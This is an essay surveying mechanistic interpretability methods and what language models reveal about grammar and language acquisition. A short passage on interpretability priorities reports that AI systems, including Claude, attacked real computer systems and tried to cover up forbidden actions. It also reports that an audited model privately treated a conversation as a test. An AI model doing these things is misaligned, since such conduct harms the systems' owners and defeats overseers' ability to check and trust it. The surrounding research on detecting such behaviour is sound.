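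The last result is expected if the model finds the state first and then its capital, but hard to explain if the model had only memorised "Austin". The researchers also fixed their labels before they measured any effects. However, they suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, which may put the model into states it never reaches on its own. Ameisen and colleagues add that they typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The experiments are good evidence that the "Texas" step matters, but they don't establish how much of the preference for "Austin" comes from that step rather than the shortcut.

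### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the loss comes from the transcoder. It had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, but its normalised error in imitating Haiku's feedforward networks was still 21.7 per cent. In a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without corrections, and its most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the two models would presumably agree more often on ordinary text.

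More is lost when researchers cut a graph down to a readable size. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the influence on a graph's important nodes that features account for. Errors and deleted nodes count against it. They give these figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
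| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is still a lot to keep in mind, and by this measure it misses about two fifths of what matters. The simplified diagrams that people can understand, like the one for Dallas, are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams, because they omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. Nobody therefore knows how complete the simplified diagrams are.

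The method also takes the attention weights as given. Claude correctly answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by picking option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't explain how the model determined that 1945 was correct. For "The keys to the cabinet", such a graph might trace a plural feature from "keys" to "are". It would not explain why the attention heads drew on "keys" rather than "cabinet", which is most of what a linguist would ask.

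A large model may not use a single simple formula even for addition. The small network that adds on a clock uses one trigonometric method throughout, but Claude combines the results of separate paths when it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, and another works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that the feature for "6 plus 9" stood for sums ending in 5, based on the texts in which it was active. They corrected this by plotting its activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can test every relevant input for a feature that seems to be about refusing requests, so labels for such features are probably less reliable.

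Surprisingly, the addition feature is also active when Claude completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the right year. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", Claude wrote 1998. This is the kind of evidence needed on Kitcher's account, because one part of the model explains answers to seemingly unrelated questions.

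### Different tools find different parts

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders captured more of the computation but divided it into less general features, so "say 'during'" exists only as a group of features that someone assembles by hand.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, with 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent were shared between runs. Breiman's small networks had varied similarly. Different dictionaries of features may each be useful, as Williams and colleagues would expect, but the variation makes it hard to claim that any one of them lists the features the model really uses.

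Neurons don't have this problem, because they are part of the model. In October 2026 the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Its author, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, had worked with Chris Olah on the image network InceptionV1. Cammarata says he and Olah misread the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. It seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but no later neuron does. Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

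Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audits treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Roughly 90 per cent of these units have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In Cammarata's view, many neurons that seem to do unrelated things developed from a single function. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

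A project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain some of the large change since then, but so do differences in counting. Cammarata accepts that the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one regards as a single thing. For example, a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, weakly, to steam engines could be counted as representing one thing or two.

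Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less, though it could still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which are related to the fact.

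A label should also help people predict when a neuron will be active. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, then gave the descriptions to a second model, the judge. The judge distinguished passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles the description. In a harder test, the judge estimated a neuron's activity on each token. Using these estimates in place of the real values repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from disabling the neuron.

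Even if most neurons have one function, a short explanation of the model may not exist. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons required for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number required rose about twentyfold. Readable parts make a single step much easier to study, but larger models still have more steps to describe.

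The residual stream can contain superposition even if every neuron represents only one feature. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the stream, and a transformer has many more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so some of those directions must overlap.

### Is a complete account out of reach?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott share Hinton's doubt that a short account exists, and they argued it as a general objection in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress them into an account a person could understand. They think complex systems are better studied from the top down, starting from patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists start from weather patterns rather than molecules.

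The results from Claude support part of this. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. But scientists rarely aim for complete explanations. Mendel's rule and the ideal gas law explain a great deal while leaving out most details. The Dallas experiments also explain why replacing one group of features changes Claude's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", though they don't describe most of Claude.

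The gas law can ignore individual molecules because their differences average out, but the details omitted from an explanation of a language model may not. For instance, when a prompt describes John giving something away, the choice of object affects some of GPT-2 small's mistakes. Researchers therefore have to find out for each behaviour whether the omitted details matter. Ruling out a hidden dangerous behaviour is even harder for an auditor, because the behaviour could lie in the omitted part. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their method would miss such a behaviour.

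If completeness is the wrong standard, we need another way to tell good partial explanations from bad ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes grading them by virtues that philosophers of science have identified, including accuracy, simplicity, scope, falsifiability and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if its details couldn't be changed while still accounting for the same facts. The account of the clock network does well on nearly all of these virtues within its tiny domain. The Dallas diagram is simple and falsifiable, but its accuracy is uncertain and it covers only a handful of prompts. The "6 plus 9" feature has much more scope, though it is only one part of a mechanism.

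Such grading is more informative than asking whether a model "has been explained", but people will still reasonably differ on how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. A teacher might want the 27-node graph of the acronym prompt, while someone looking for a fault might want all 236 nodes.

### Laws of training

A short account may also be easier to find for how models learn than for what they have learned. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, hope for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of training modelled on physics. They point out that researchers know the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule for updating weights, and can record every value during training. The obstacle is complexity. Physicists studying complex systems look for simplified cases they can solve exactly and for laws about aggregate quantities,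 and Simon and colleagues think both are appearing in deep learning. One such law describes how a model's error falls as its size and training data grow.

Deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, are among the cases that can be solved. The smallest has two weights, a and b, and computes a·b·x when the right answer is s·x. Suppose both weights start at the same small value and training continuously follows the slope of half the squared error, with inputs scaled so that x² averages 1. Their product u = ab then changes at the rate

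du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product of the weights, u, hardly changes while it is small, then rises quickly and levels off at s, the strength of the regularity being learned. If u starts at 0.01, it reaches half its final value after 2.3 units of time when s = 1, but after only 1.3 when s = 2. So the network learns suddenly without any sudden change in the training procedure, and it learns a stronger regularity sooner. Inspecting the finished weights would show that their product is s, but not why learning took that course.

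Explanations of this kind are closer to Hempel's account than circuits are, because they derive an outcome from general equations and starting conditions. But they answer different questions from circuits. A law about average error would not explain why Claude completes a sentence with "Austin", and a model with two weights is much simpler than one that learns when to write "are". Simon and colleagues expect the two kinds of research to help each other, with learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology.

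### Two laboratories change direction

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. They had tested whether the features these autoencoders find help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes, trained directly on the model's activations, did better, including on requests unlike those in the training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

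If the features were the variables that the model uses, one would expect them to help with unfamiliar requests, and here they didn't. They may still describe part of a mechanism even if they make a poor detector. Neurons have had similar results so far. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

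By December 2025, the DeepMind team had given up what it called ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it said it would instead work directly on problems that matter for making AI go well, choosing those where it had an advantage over other researchers.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives concern urgency rather than whether such an account is possible in principle. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write is becoming a less reliable way to detect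 problems. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to this.

Lindsey reports more success translating a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although it had not written that it was. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Even a true description would have the same limits as a probe's result.

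## Grammatical structure found inside language models

Researchers who apply these methods to grammar usually begin with the choice of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, and Kodner and colleagues warn that a model can get such sentences right through shallow heuristics. Interventions help researchers find out whether it does, but the findings are about the model, not about how people handle grammar.

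### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM with 1,300 units trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. They disabled one unit at a time and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Two units had an unusually large effect. Without unit 776, accuracy after fragments like "The boys near the car" fell from 92 to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. Without unit 988, accuracy after fragments like "The boy near the cars" fell from 87 to 54 per cent. Disabling unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and disabling unit 988 only when it was singular.

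An LSTM unit updates its stored value at each word:

new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1. In the plural unit, i is high at "boys", so the unit stores a new value. During "near the car", f stays close to 1 and i close to 0, so "car" cannot overwrite it. The input gate stays slightly open for one more word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "key rings", whose number depends on the second noun.

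To find what controls the gates, the researchers trained a regression to predict from the network's activity how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence, then examined the units that contributed most to the prediction. One of them, unit 1150, is active from the subject to its verb, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the two number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, far more strongly than typical connections do. The number units therefore keep what they have stored while unit 1150 is active.

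This comes close to what the mechanistic account of explanation requires, because it identifies parts, what each does and how they are connected. But the evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the other two. It did not stand out when the researchers disabled units one at a time, but accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun fell when they disabled it together with the other units that track syntax. They also didn't trace how unit 1150 detects that a subject's verb has not yet appeared.

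Another ten units encode the number of whichever noun came last. These help with easy sentences, but after "The boys near the car" they favour a singular verb. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two long-range units almost always encoded the correct number even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suggested that the short-range units may have interfered. If so, the network's errors come from a conflict between two processes, only one of which follows sentence structure.

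Later work extended the approach to transformers. Sophie Hao and Tal Linzen reported in 2023 that the verb forms transformers produce depend on a linear encoding of the subject's grammatical number. In 2025 Daria Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that large language models use the same units for different types of agreement. A unified account in Kitcher's sense needs this kind of evidence.

### Moving a gap from one construction to another

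In "What did she buy?", the object of "buy" is "what", which appears at the front of the sentence instead of after the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap. Relative clauses ("the book that she bought") also have gaps, and according to many theories, a single abstract mechanism underlies all such constructions, however different they look.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether this is true of three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. They wrote templates for seven constructions, each with a matching version that has no gap. These are four of them, with the expected continuation in brackets:

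| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] |

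They used distributed alignment search with a single dimension, so a swap at a given layer and word position copies only what lies along one direction a, of length 1, from the source (with a gap) to the base (without one):

h_new = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·a) a

The score adds the natural logarithms of two probability ratios, that of the original continuation to the new one before the swap and that of the new one to the original after it. Suppose "him" was 8 times as probable as a full stop before the swap, and the full stop was 4 times as probable as "him" afterwards. The score would be ln 8 + ln 4, or about 3.5.

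The researchers then learned directions from all the constructions except one and tested them on the one left out. The swaps still made the model expect a gap, and their effects were significantly larger there than on two control tasks. One control was subject-verb agreement across a similar distance, as in "The boy that the man liked is". The other contrasted verbs like "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs like "liked", which need an object, to check that the direction did not merely make a full stop more likely.

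Transfer to clefts is better evidence than a high score on the training construction, because a direction that reflected some peculiarity of embedded questions should not transfer. A single direction is also too simple to act as a lookup table.

The transfer was uneven in ways that standard linguistic theories don't predict. It was stronger when both sentences were about people ("who") or both about things ("what"). For swaps at the verb in the smallest model, the regression implies that such a match raised the score by about 4.3. Including the tested construction in the training set raised it by only about 0.5, which was not statistically significant. Part of the effect of a match may come from how the score is measured. The competing continuation is usually "him" for people and "it" for things, and a direction learned by suppressing one word may suppress the other less well.

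Mechanisms also tended, weakly, to transfer from common constructions to rare ones. In a sample of 16,622 sentences from the web, Boguraev and colleagues counted 308 embedded questions but only 20 clefts and 6 cases of topicalization. They suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom in training for a model to develop a separate mechanism for each, so it reuses one from a similar common construction. But the mechanism for relative clauses, the most common type with 504 cases, transferred poorly to the other constructions, and little transferred to topicalization. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how little these constructions have in common with the rest. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

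Directions learned from one-clause sentences also worked less well in longer ones such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". Their effect dropped at "said" and recovered only gradually, up to the second verb. A fully general rule for gaps would not depend on how many clause boundaries separate the filler from the gap.

Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and a training set of about 100 million words. They compared questions with topicalization:

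| Direction learned from | Score on questions | Score on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The scores are logarithms, so the differences are larger than they look. On topicalization, the direction learned from questions changes the odds by a factor of about 500, and the one learned from topicalization changes them by a factor of about 18,000. Topicalization also transferred better to questions than questions did to topicalization, although the researchers had expected the opposite because topicalization is rare. This asymmetry disappeared with further training.

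Desai and Nair emphasise that the model's representations are specific to constructions and particular words, whereas Boguraev and colleagues emphasise the shared structure. The two studies have similar results, and both descriptions fit them because the models have a common component that affects several constructions and others that don't carry over.

### Number, gender and tense across languages

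A language model can also share its representation of a grammatical category across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 languages in two models with 8 billion weights each: Llama 3, whose training text was over 90 per cent English, and Aya 23, built for those 23 languages.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model. They also trained a probe for every combination of language and grammatical category, such as number in French, and found the 32 features that most affected each probe's output. For a given category, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The two models had similar results, so training on a balanced mixture of languages doesn't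 seem necessary for a model to use the same features across languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features to see whether the probes depended on them. When they removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy on Llama 3 fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter of these features with the widest reach lowered it to 64 per cent. This intervention changed only what the probes receive, so it shows which features the probes use to detect number or gender. The model itself might use others when it writes.

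In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues therefore intervened while the model was translating among English, French, German and Turkish. For each category, they set one feature to a multiple of its highest normal value. Activating a feature for the past tense, for example, should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. This often changed the category as intended without affecting the others, but for some categories it often failed. Extreme settings sometimes made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Some features with a large effect on a probe also had little effect on what the model wrote.

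The experiments are good evidence that these models reuse some grammatical features from one language to another, but weaker evidence that they carry out agreement the same way in each. A model could have a single feature for "plural" in French and English and still use different steps in each language to get from the subject to the verb. Javier Ferrando's 2024 work, which Brinkmann and colleagues cite, examined those steps more directly and found that the mechanisms of subject-verb agreement are consistent across languages.

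### Two rules in one network

Researchers who study a finished model can't easily tell why it learned one rule rather than another that fits most of its training text. One solution is to train small models on text that fits both rules equally well. Consider turning this statement into a question:

My walrus does move the dogs that do wait.
Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?

One could turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, a linear rule that depends only on word order. One could also move the main verb's auxiliary, a hierarchical rule that depends on how words group into phrases. Both rules give the right question when the sentence has only one auxiliary. But for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" instead of "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

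Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers from scratch on examples that fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule, then tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. On this test, the linear rule would score 0 per cent and the hierarchical rule 100. The study compared several training objectives on five tasks, including agreement in fragments like "my zebra by the yaks". Nearly all the networks mastered the familiar sentence types. Only ordinary language modelling, which scores the prediction of every word, consistently led to high test scores on all five tasks. The other objectives scored only the output sentence or a few chosen words. Even with language modelling, the average for English questions was about 75 per cent. Some runs reached 100, while others that differed only in their random starting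 point did much worse.

To see what the networks had learned, the researchers removed attention heads without changing the remaining weights. They started with a network that had completed 15,000 training steps and scored 30 per cent on the test. They searched for heads to remove using 100 sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule, and the remaining network scored 100 per cent. A search with the opposite aim left a network that scored 0 per cent but still handled the familiar types perfectly. Heads for both rules remained through most of training, even as the whole network's behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule.

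A search like this might assemble a rule from parts that the network never used together. The same searches failed on untrained networks, but those contain little that a search could assemble. More convincingly, when the researchers added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, they could no longer find heads that followed the linear rule with any of the 128 search settings they tried. However, in networks with just one head per layer, the searches on average found neither rule. Nobody knows what these networks do instead, although they scored about 70 per cent, better than networks with four heads per layer.

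Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference for hierarchy in terms of simplicity. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar given some data is

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits, and the second is larger for simpler grammars. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and reuse the description wherever such a phrase occurs. This can make it simpler overall for a language model, which has to predict every word, even though a linear rule looks simpler for picking one auxiliary. On versions of the agreement task, transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar had the higher probability. In one case a linear grammar had the higher probability, and the transformers failed to generalise hierarchically. This supports the explanation, but it is a correlation over a few artificial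 data sets and does not show how training arrives at the simpler grammar.

### What it takes to have a rule

The half-trained network makes it hard to decide what counts as having a rule of grammar. It gets 70 per cent of the test wrong, so its answers suggest that it lacks the hierarchical rule, but it contains some heads that would follow the rule perfectly if the others were removed.

Faultless behaviour is too strict a standard for saying that a model has a grammatical rule. Futrell and Mahowald cite a finding that people produce the right verb in 85 per cent of difficult agreement sentences, and few linguists would conclude that English speakers have no agreement rule. It also seems too strict to require a part of the model that only applies the rule. The direction for gaps affects many constructions, but by different amounts, and Boguraev and colleagues ask how systematic such effects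 must be before a behaviour counts as rule-like. They say their results can't show whether the models only approximate English grammar or the grammar itself is less tidy than linguists assume.

Futrell and Mahowald approach the problem using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of real patterns. According to OUPblog, data contain a pattern if a description shorter than the full data is enough to transmit them, and are random otherwise. The standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rules, and no cell belongs to one for long, but someone who knows about them can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell.

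On this view, a linguistic theory can be true of a language model even if no single part of the model matches it. "The verb agrees with the head of the subject" would be a real pattern if it let us describe and predict the model's behavior far more briefly than a list of its weights would.

The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman object that this may get Dennett's idea backwards. In the Game of Life, complicated patterns emerge from simple rules, whereas Futrell and Mahowald use a simple theory to describe a complicated network. Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head.

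In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. You believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though you may never have thought about it, and probably nothing in your brain consistently corresponds to that belief. Attributing it to you still helps predict what you will say and do. The reply seems right that a pattern can be real even if the system underneath is complicated. Real patterns require a short description that works, such as the ideal gas law.

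Boguraev and colleagues changed a model's predictions in several constructions by intervening along the same direction in its activations, so part of the pattern is in the model's internal states. A rule could instead be a real pattern only in the sentences a model writes, and then studying outputs would be enough to establish it.

A rule can also qualify as a real pattern fairly easily. "Agree with the nearest noun" is a real pattern in a half-trained model because it predicts most of that model's choices. To decide which rule a model has, researchers still have to test predictions about new sentences and interventions, as they would for any algorithm.

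### How clear the answers will be

Millière (2026) responded to Futrell and Mahowald in a commentary called *Keeping It Real*. By their account, Millière likes the idea of real patterns but thinks they undersell interpretability, which can test "which algorithms statistical learners converge on to solve linguistic tasks". Futrell and Mahowald share the enthusiasm for interpretability but expect less clear answers, writing that "it's possible that we will have to get more comfortable with shades of gray". Their reasons are that networks spread information over many units, many of the computations are approximate, and the results of interpretability methods need interpreting too.

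The LSTM results best support Millière's view. Three of the model's 1,300 units handle much of long-distance agreement, and how they do it can be explained in a few sentences. The transformer results are closer to what Futrell and Mahowald expect. The direction for gaps works better for some constructions than for others, and the small transformers contain attention heads for two incompatible rules.

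A mixed answer can still be precise. If a network contains heads for both rules, researchers can identify them, find sentences where the rules give different answers, and measure which rule prevails at each stage of training. That would explain the network's output better than saying it follows either rule alone. No such description exists yet for the networks with one head per layer.

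## From a model's grammar to the human capacity for language

Kodner and colleagues compare studying language models to learn about human language with studying aeroplanes to learn how birds fly. Someone who understood every part of an aeroplane would still not know how a sparrow stays up. But aeroplanes do refute the claim that nothing can fly without flapping its wings. Language models could likewise refute claims linguists have made about what any learner needs to acquire a language. A model that acquires a language without one of these supposed requirements is a counterexample, even if it works nothing like a person.

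### How possibly and how actually

A how-possibly explanation is an account of how a phenomenon could come about. A how-actually explanation identifies the mechanism that does bring it about.

Suzuki and Sugawara illustrate the first kind with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated housing. Schelling placed two types of token on a grid and moved any token that had less than a certain share of neighbours, for instance a third, of its own type. This mild preference was enough to produce segregation. The grid resembles no real city, and Schelling didn't try to show that it did, but the model still undermined the belief that segregation must come from strong racist preferences or systematic discrimination. It didn't show how any actual city became segregated, and discrimination may well have been the cause in many.

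The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff uses the term "minimal model" for such a model, which need not resemble anything real. A minimal model can lower our confidence in a claim of the form "Y is impossible without X" if it is a credible case of Y without X. Schelling's model is credible because we can easily imagine people with mild preferences about their neighbours. If the tokens had segregated only under some bizarre rule, the model would have persuaded few people.

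Suzuki and Sugawara use this distinction to sort out three positions on language models. Insulationists think the models are irrelevant to linguistics. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) put this most bluntly in *Large language models are not about natural language*, calling the models "useless for linguistics". Eliminativists such as Piantadosi think the models can replace linguistic theories. Conciliationists, who include Millière as well as Futrell and Mahowald, use the models to test and refine theories. According to Suzuki and Sugawara, insulationists notice that the models give no how-actually explanation of human language but overlook that they may give a how-possibly one. Eliminativists mistake a how-possibly explanation for a how-actually one. Suzuki and Sugawara think conciliationists come closest to the right view but don't say exactly what the models contribute.

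This diagnosis seems right. Suzuki and Sugawara also place models on a continuum between how-possibly and how-actually explanations, and say that training a model on child-sized data moves it towards the how-actually end. This last claim is less convincing. Such training makes a how-possibly explanation more credible, but a model could learn from exactly what a child hears and still work nothing like a child.

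### Is innate grammar necessary?

The best-known claim of necessity in linguistics is the poverty of the stimulus argument:

1. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many different grammars.
2. Children nevertheless arrive at the right grammar quickly and reliably.
3. No learner could do this from such input without innate constraints specific to language.
4. Therefore children have such constraints, which Chomsky calls universal grammar.

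A language model bears only on the third step. It is a counterexample if it has no constraints specific to language, learns from input no richer than a child's, and really acquires the right grammar. Critics dispute that models meet each of these conditions.

Some linguists have defended a stronger version of the third step, on which no amount of input would be enough, often citing a theorem E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Suppose a learner hears only correct sentences and has to work out how many times a language allows speakers to repeat "very". A learner who always guesses the highest number heard so far will never be right about a language with no limit. A learner who guesses that there is no limit when the limit is five will never hear a correct sentence that contradicts the guess. Gold showed that for many common classes of languages, no strategy is guaranteed to succeed on every language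 in the class. Millière points out that real children are very unlikely to face the task as Gold defined it, and that the theorem doesn't show that learning requires innate grammar. Models trained on trillions of words have learned grammatical structure from text, which is good evidence against the strong version. But because children learn from far fewer words, the models are poor evidence about them.

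Kodner and colleagues argue that the models have constraints too. Researchers constantly adjust architectures because the choice affects what a network learns. In a 2020 experiment, Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a small data set that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers learned the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks, best known for image recognition, learned the linear one. There is also a mathematical reason to expect constraints. With realistic amounts of time and data, no known method can learn every language that a computer could describe. Kodner and colleagues say that if a model ever learns grammar from as little input as a child gets, it will be because something restricts the grammars it considers. They ask what that would be if not some form of universal grammar.

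In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald answer that a bias can be soft (it makes some grammars less likely at the outset without excluding any) and general (it also helps with tasks other than language). On this view, a successful model would refute the claim that learners need hard constraints specific to language, but not the claim that they need some bias. Piantadosi claimed more than this, but the weaker result would still be enough to block the argument's conclusion.

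### Training on a child's share of words

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The challenge is a competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. Winning entries in the first round did better than Llama 2, a model trained on trillions of words. Millière reports that the best model came within about 3 per cent of the human score on BLiMP, the set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

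The number of words in the training set understates how much text these models process, because most of them go through their data several times (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*). Ten passes over 100 million words make a billion words, and a child who heard 7 million a year would need more than 140 years to hear that many. The organisers argued that people also return to language they remember, and at first set no limit on passes. Suzuki and Sugawara say that many top models used hundreds or thousands. The third round introduced a limit of ten.

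The text is also unlike what children hear. In the first round, about 5 per cent of it was speech directed at children and 31 per cent was film subtitles. One winner in the third round used no speech directed at children. Many of the best models also learn by filling in missing words from the words on both sides, whereas a listener has heard only the words that came before.

Differences between a model and a child weaken the counterexample when they favor the model, as repeated passes over the training text and edited prose do. The model's inability to see objects, gestures or faces doesn't weaken it. As Millière argues, if a model learns grammar without seeing these, a child who sees them should be able to learn it too.

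It is also uncertain how much grammar these models acquire, since Kodner and colleagues showed that a crude rule about word order would solve BLiMP's agreement items. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues used a harder test in 2023. They trained LSTMs and transformers on 9.6 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, then tested whether the models formed yes-or-no questions by the hierarchical rule. Neither did, and the models tended to rely on word order or particular words instead. Their failure is weaker evidence for innate grammar than success would have been against it, because failure shows only that these models could not learn the rule from this text.

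The clearest how-possibly explanations concern single constructions. Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied phrases like "a lovely five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They removed every such phrase from a 100-million-word training set, and models trained on the rest could still handle the construction, probably by generalising from related constructions that are more common. Nobody could control a child's input like this. The experiment suggests that a learner needs neither direct examples of this construction nor innate knowledge of it.

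For grammar as a whole, the evidence is mixed. Bazin and colleagues find that models trained on realistic text generally remain below human level, and that making the text more realistic does not consistently help. *A promise of LLMs*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, concludes that current architectures are not sufficient for learning the right generalisations from a plausible amount of data. That conclusion is fair, but it leaves open whether these architectures lack innate grammar or something else that children have. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth BabyLM round, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English and so will also test whether the results hold beyond English.

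### Impossible languages

In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An impossible language is one that people supposedly cannot learn as a native language, for instance because its rules depend on counting words. If a model learns such languages as easily as English, the objection goes, it cannot explain why human languages have the form they do.

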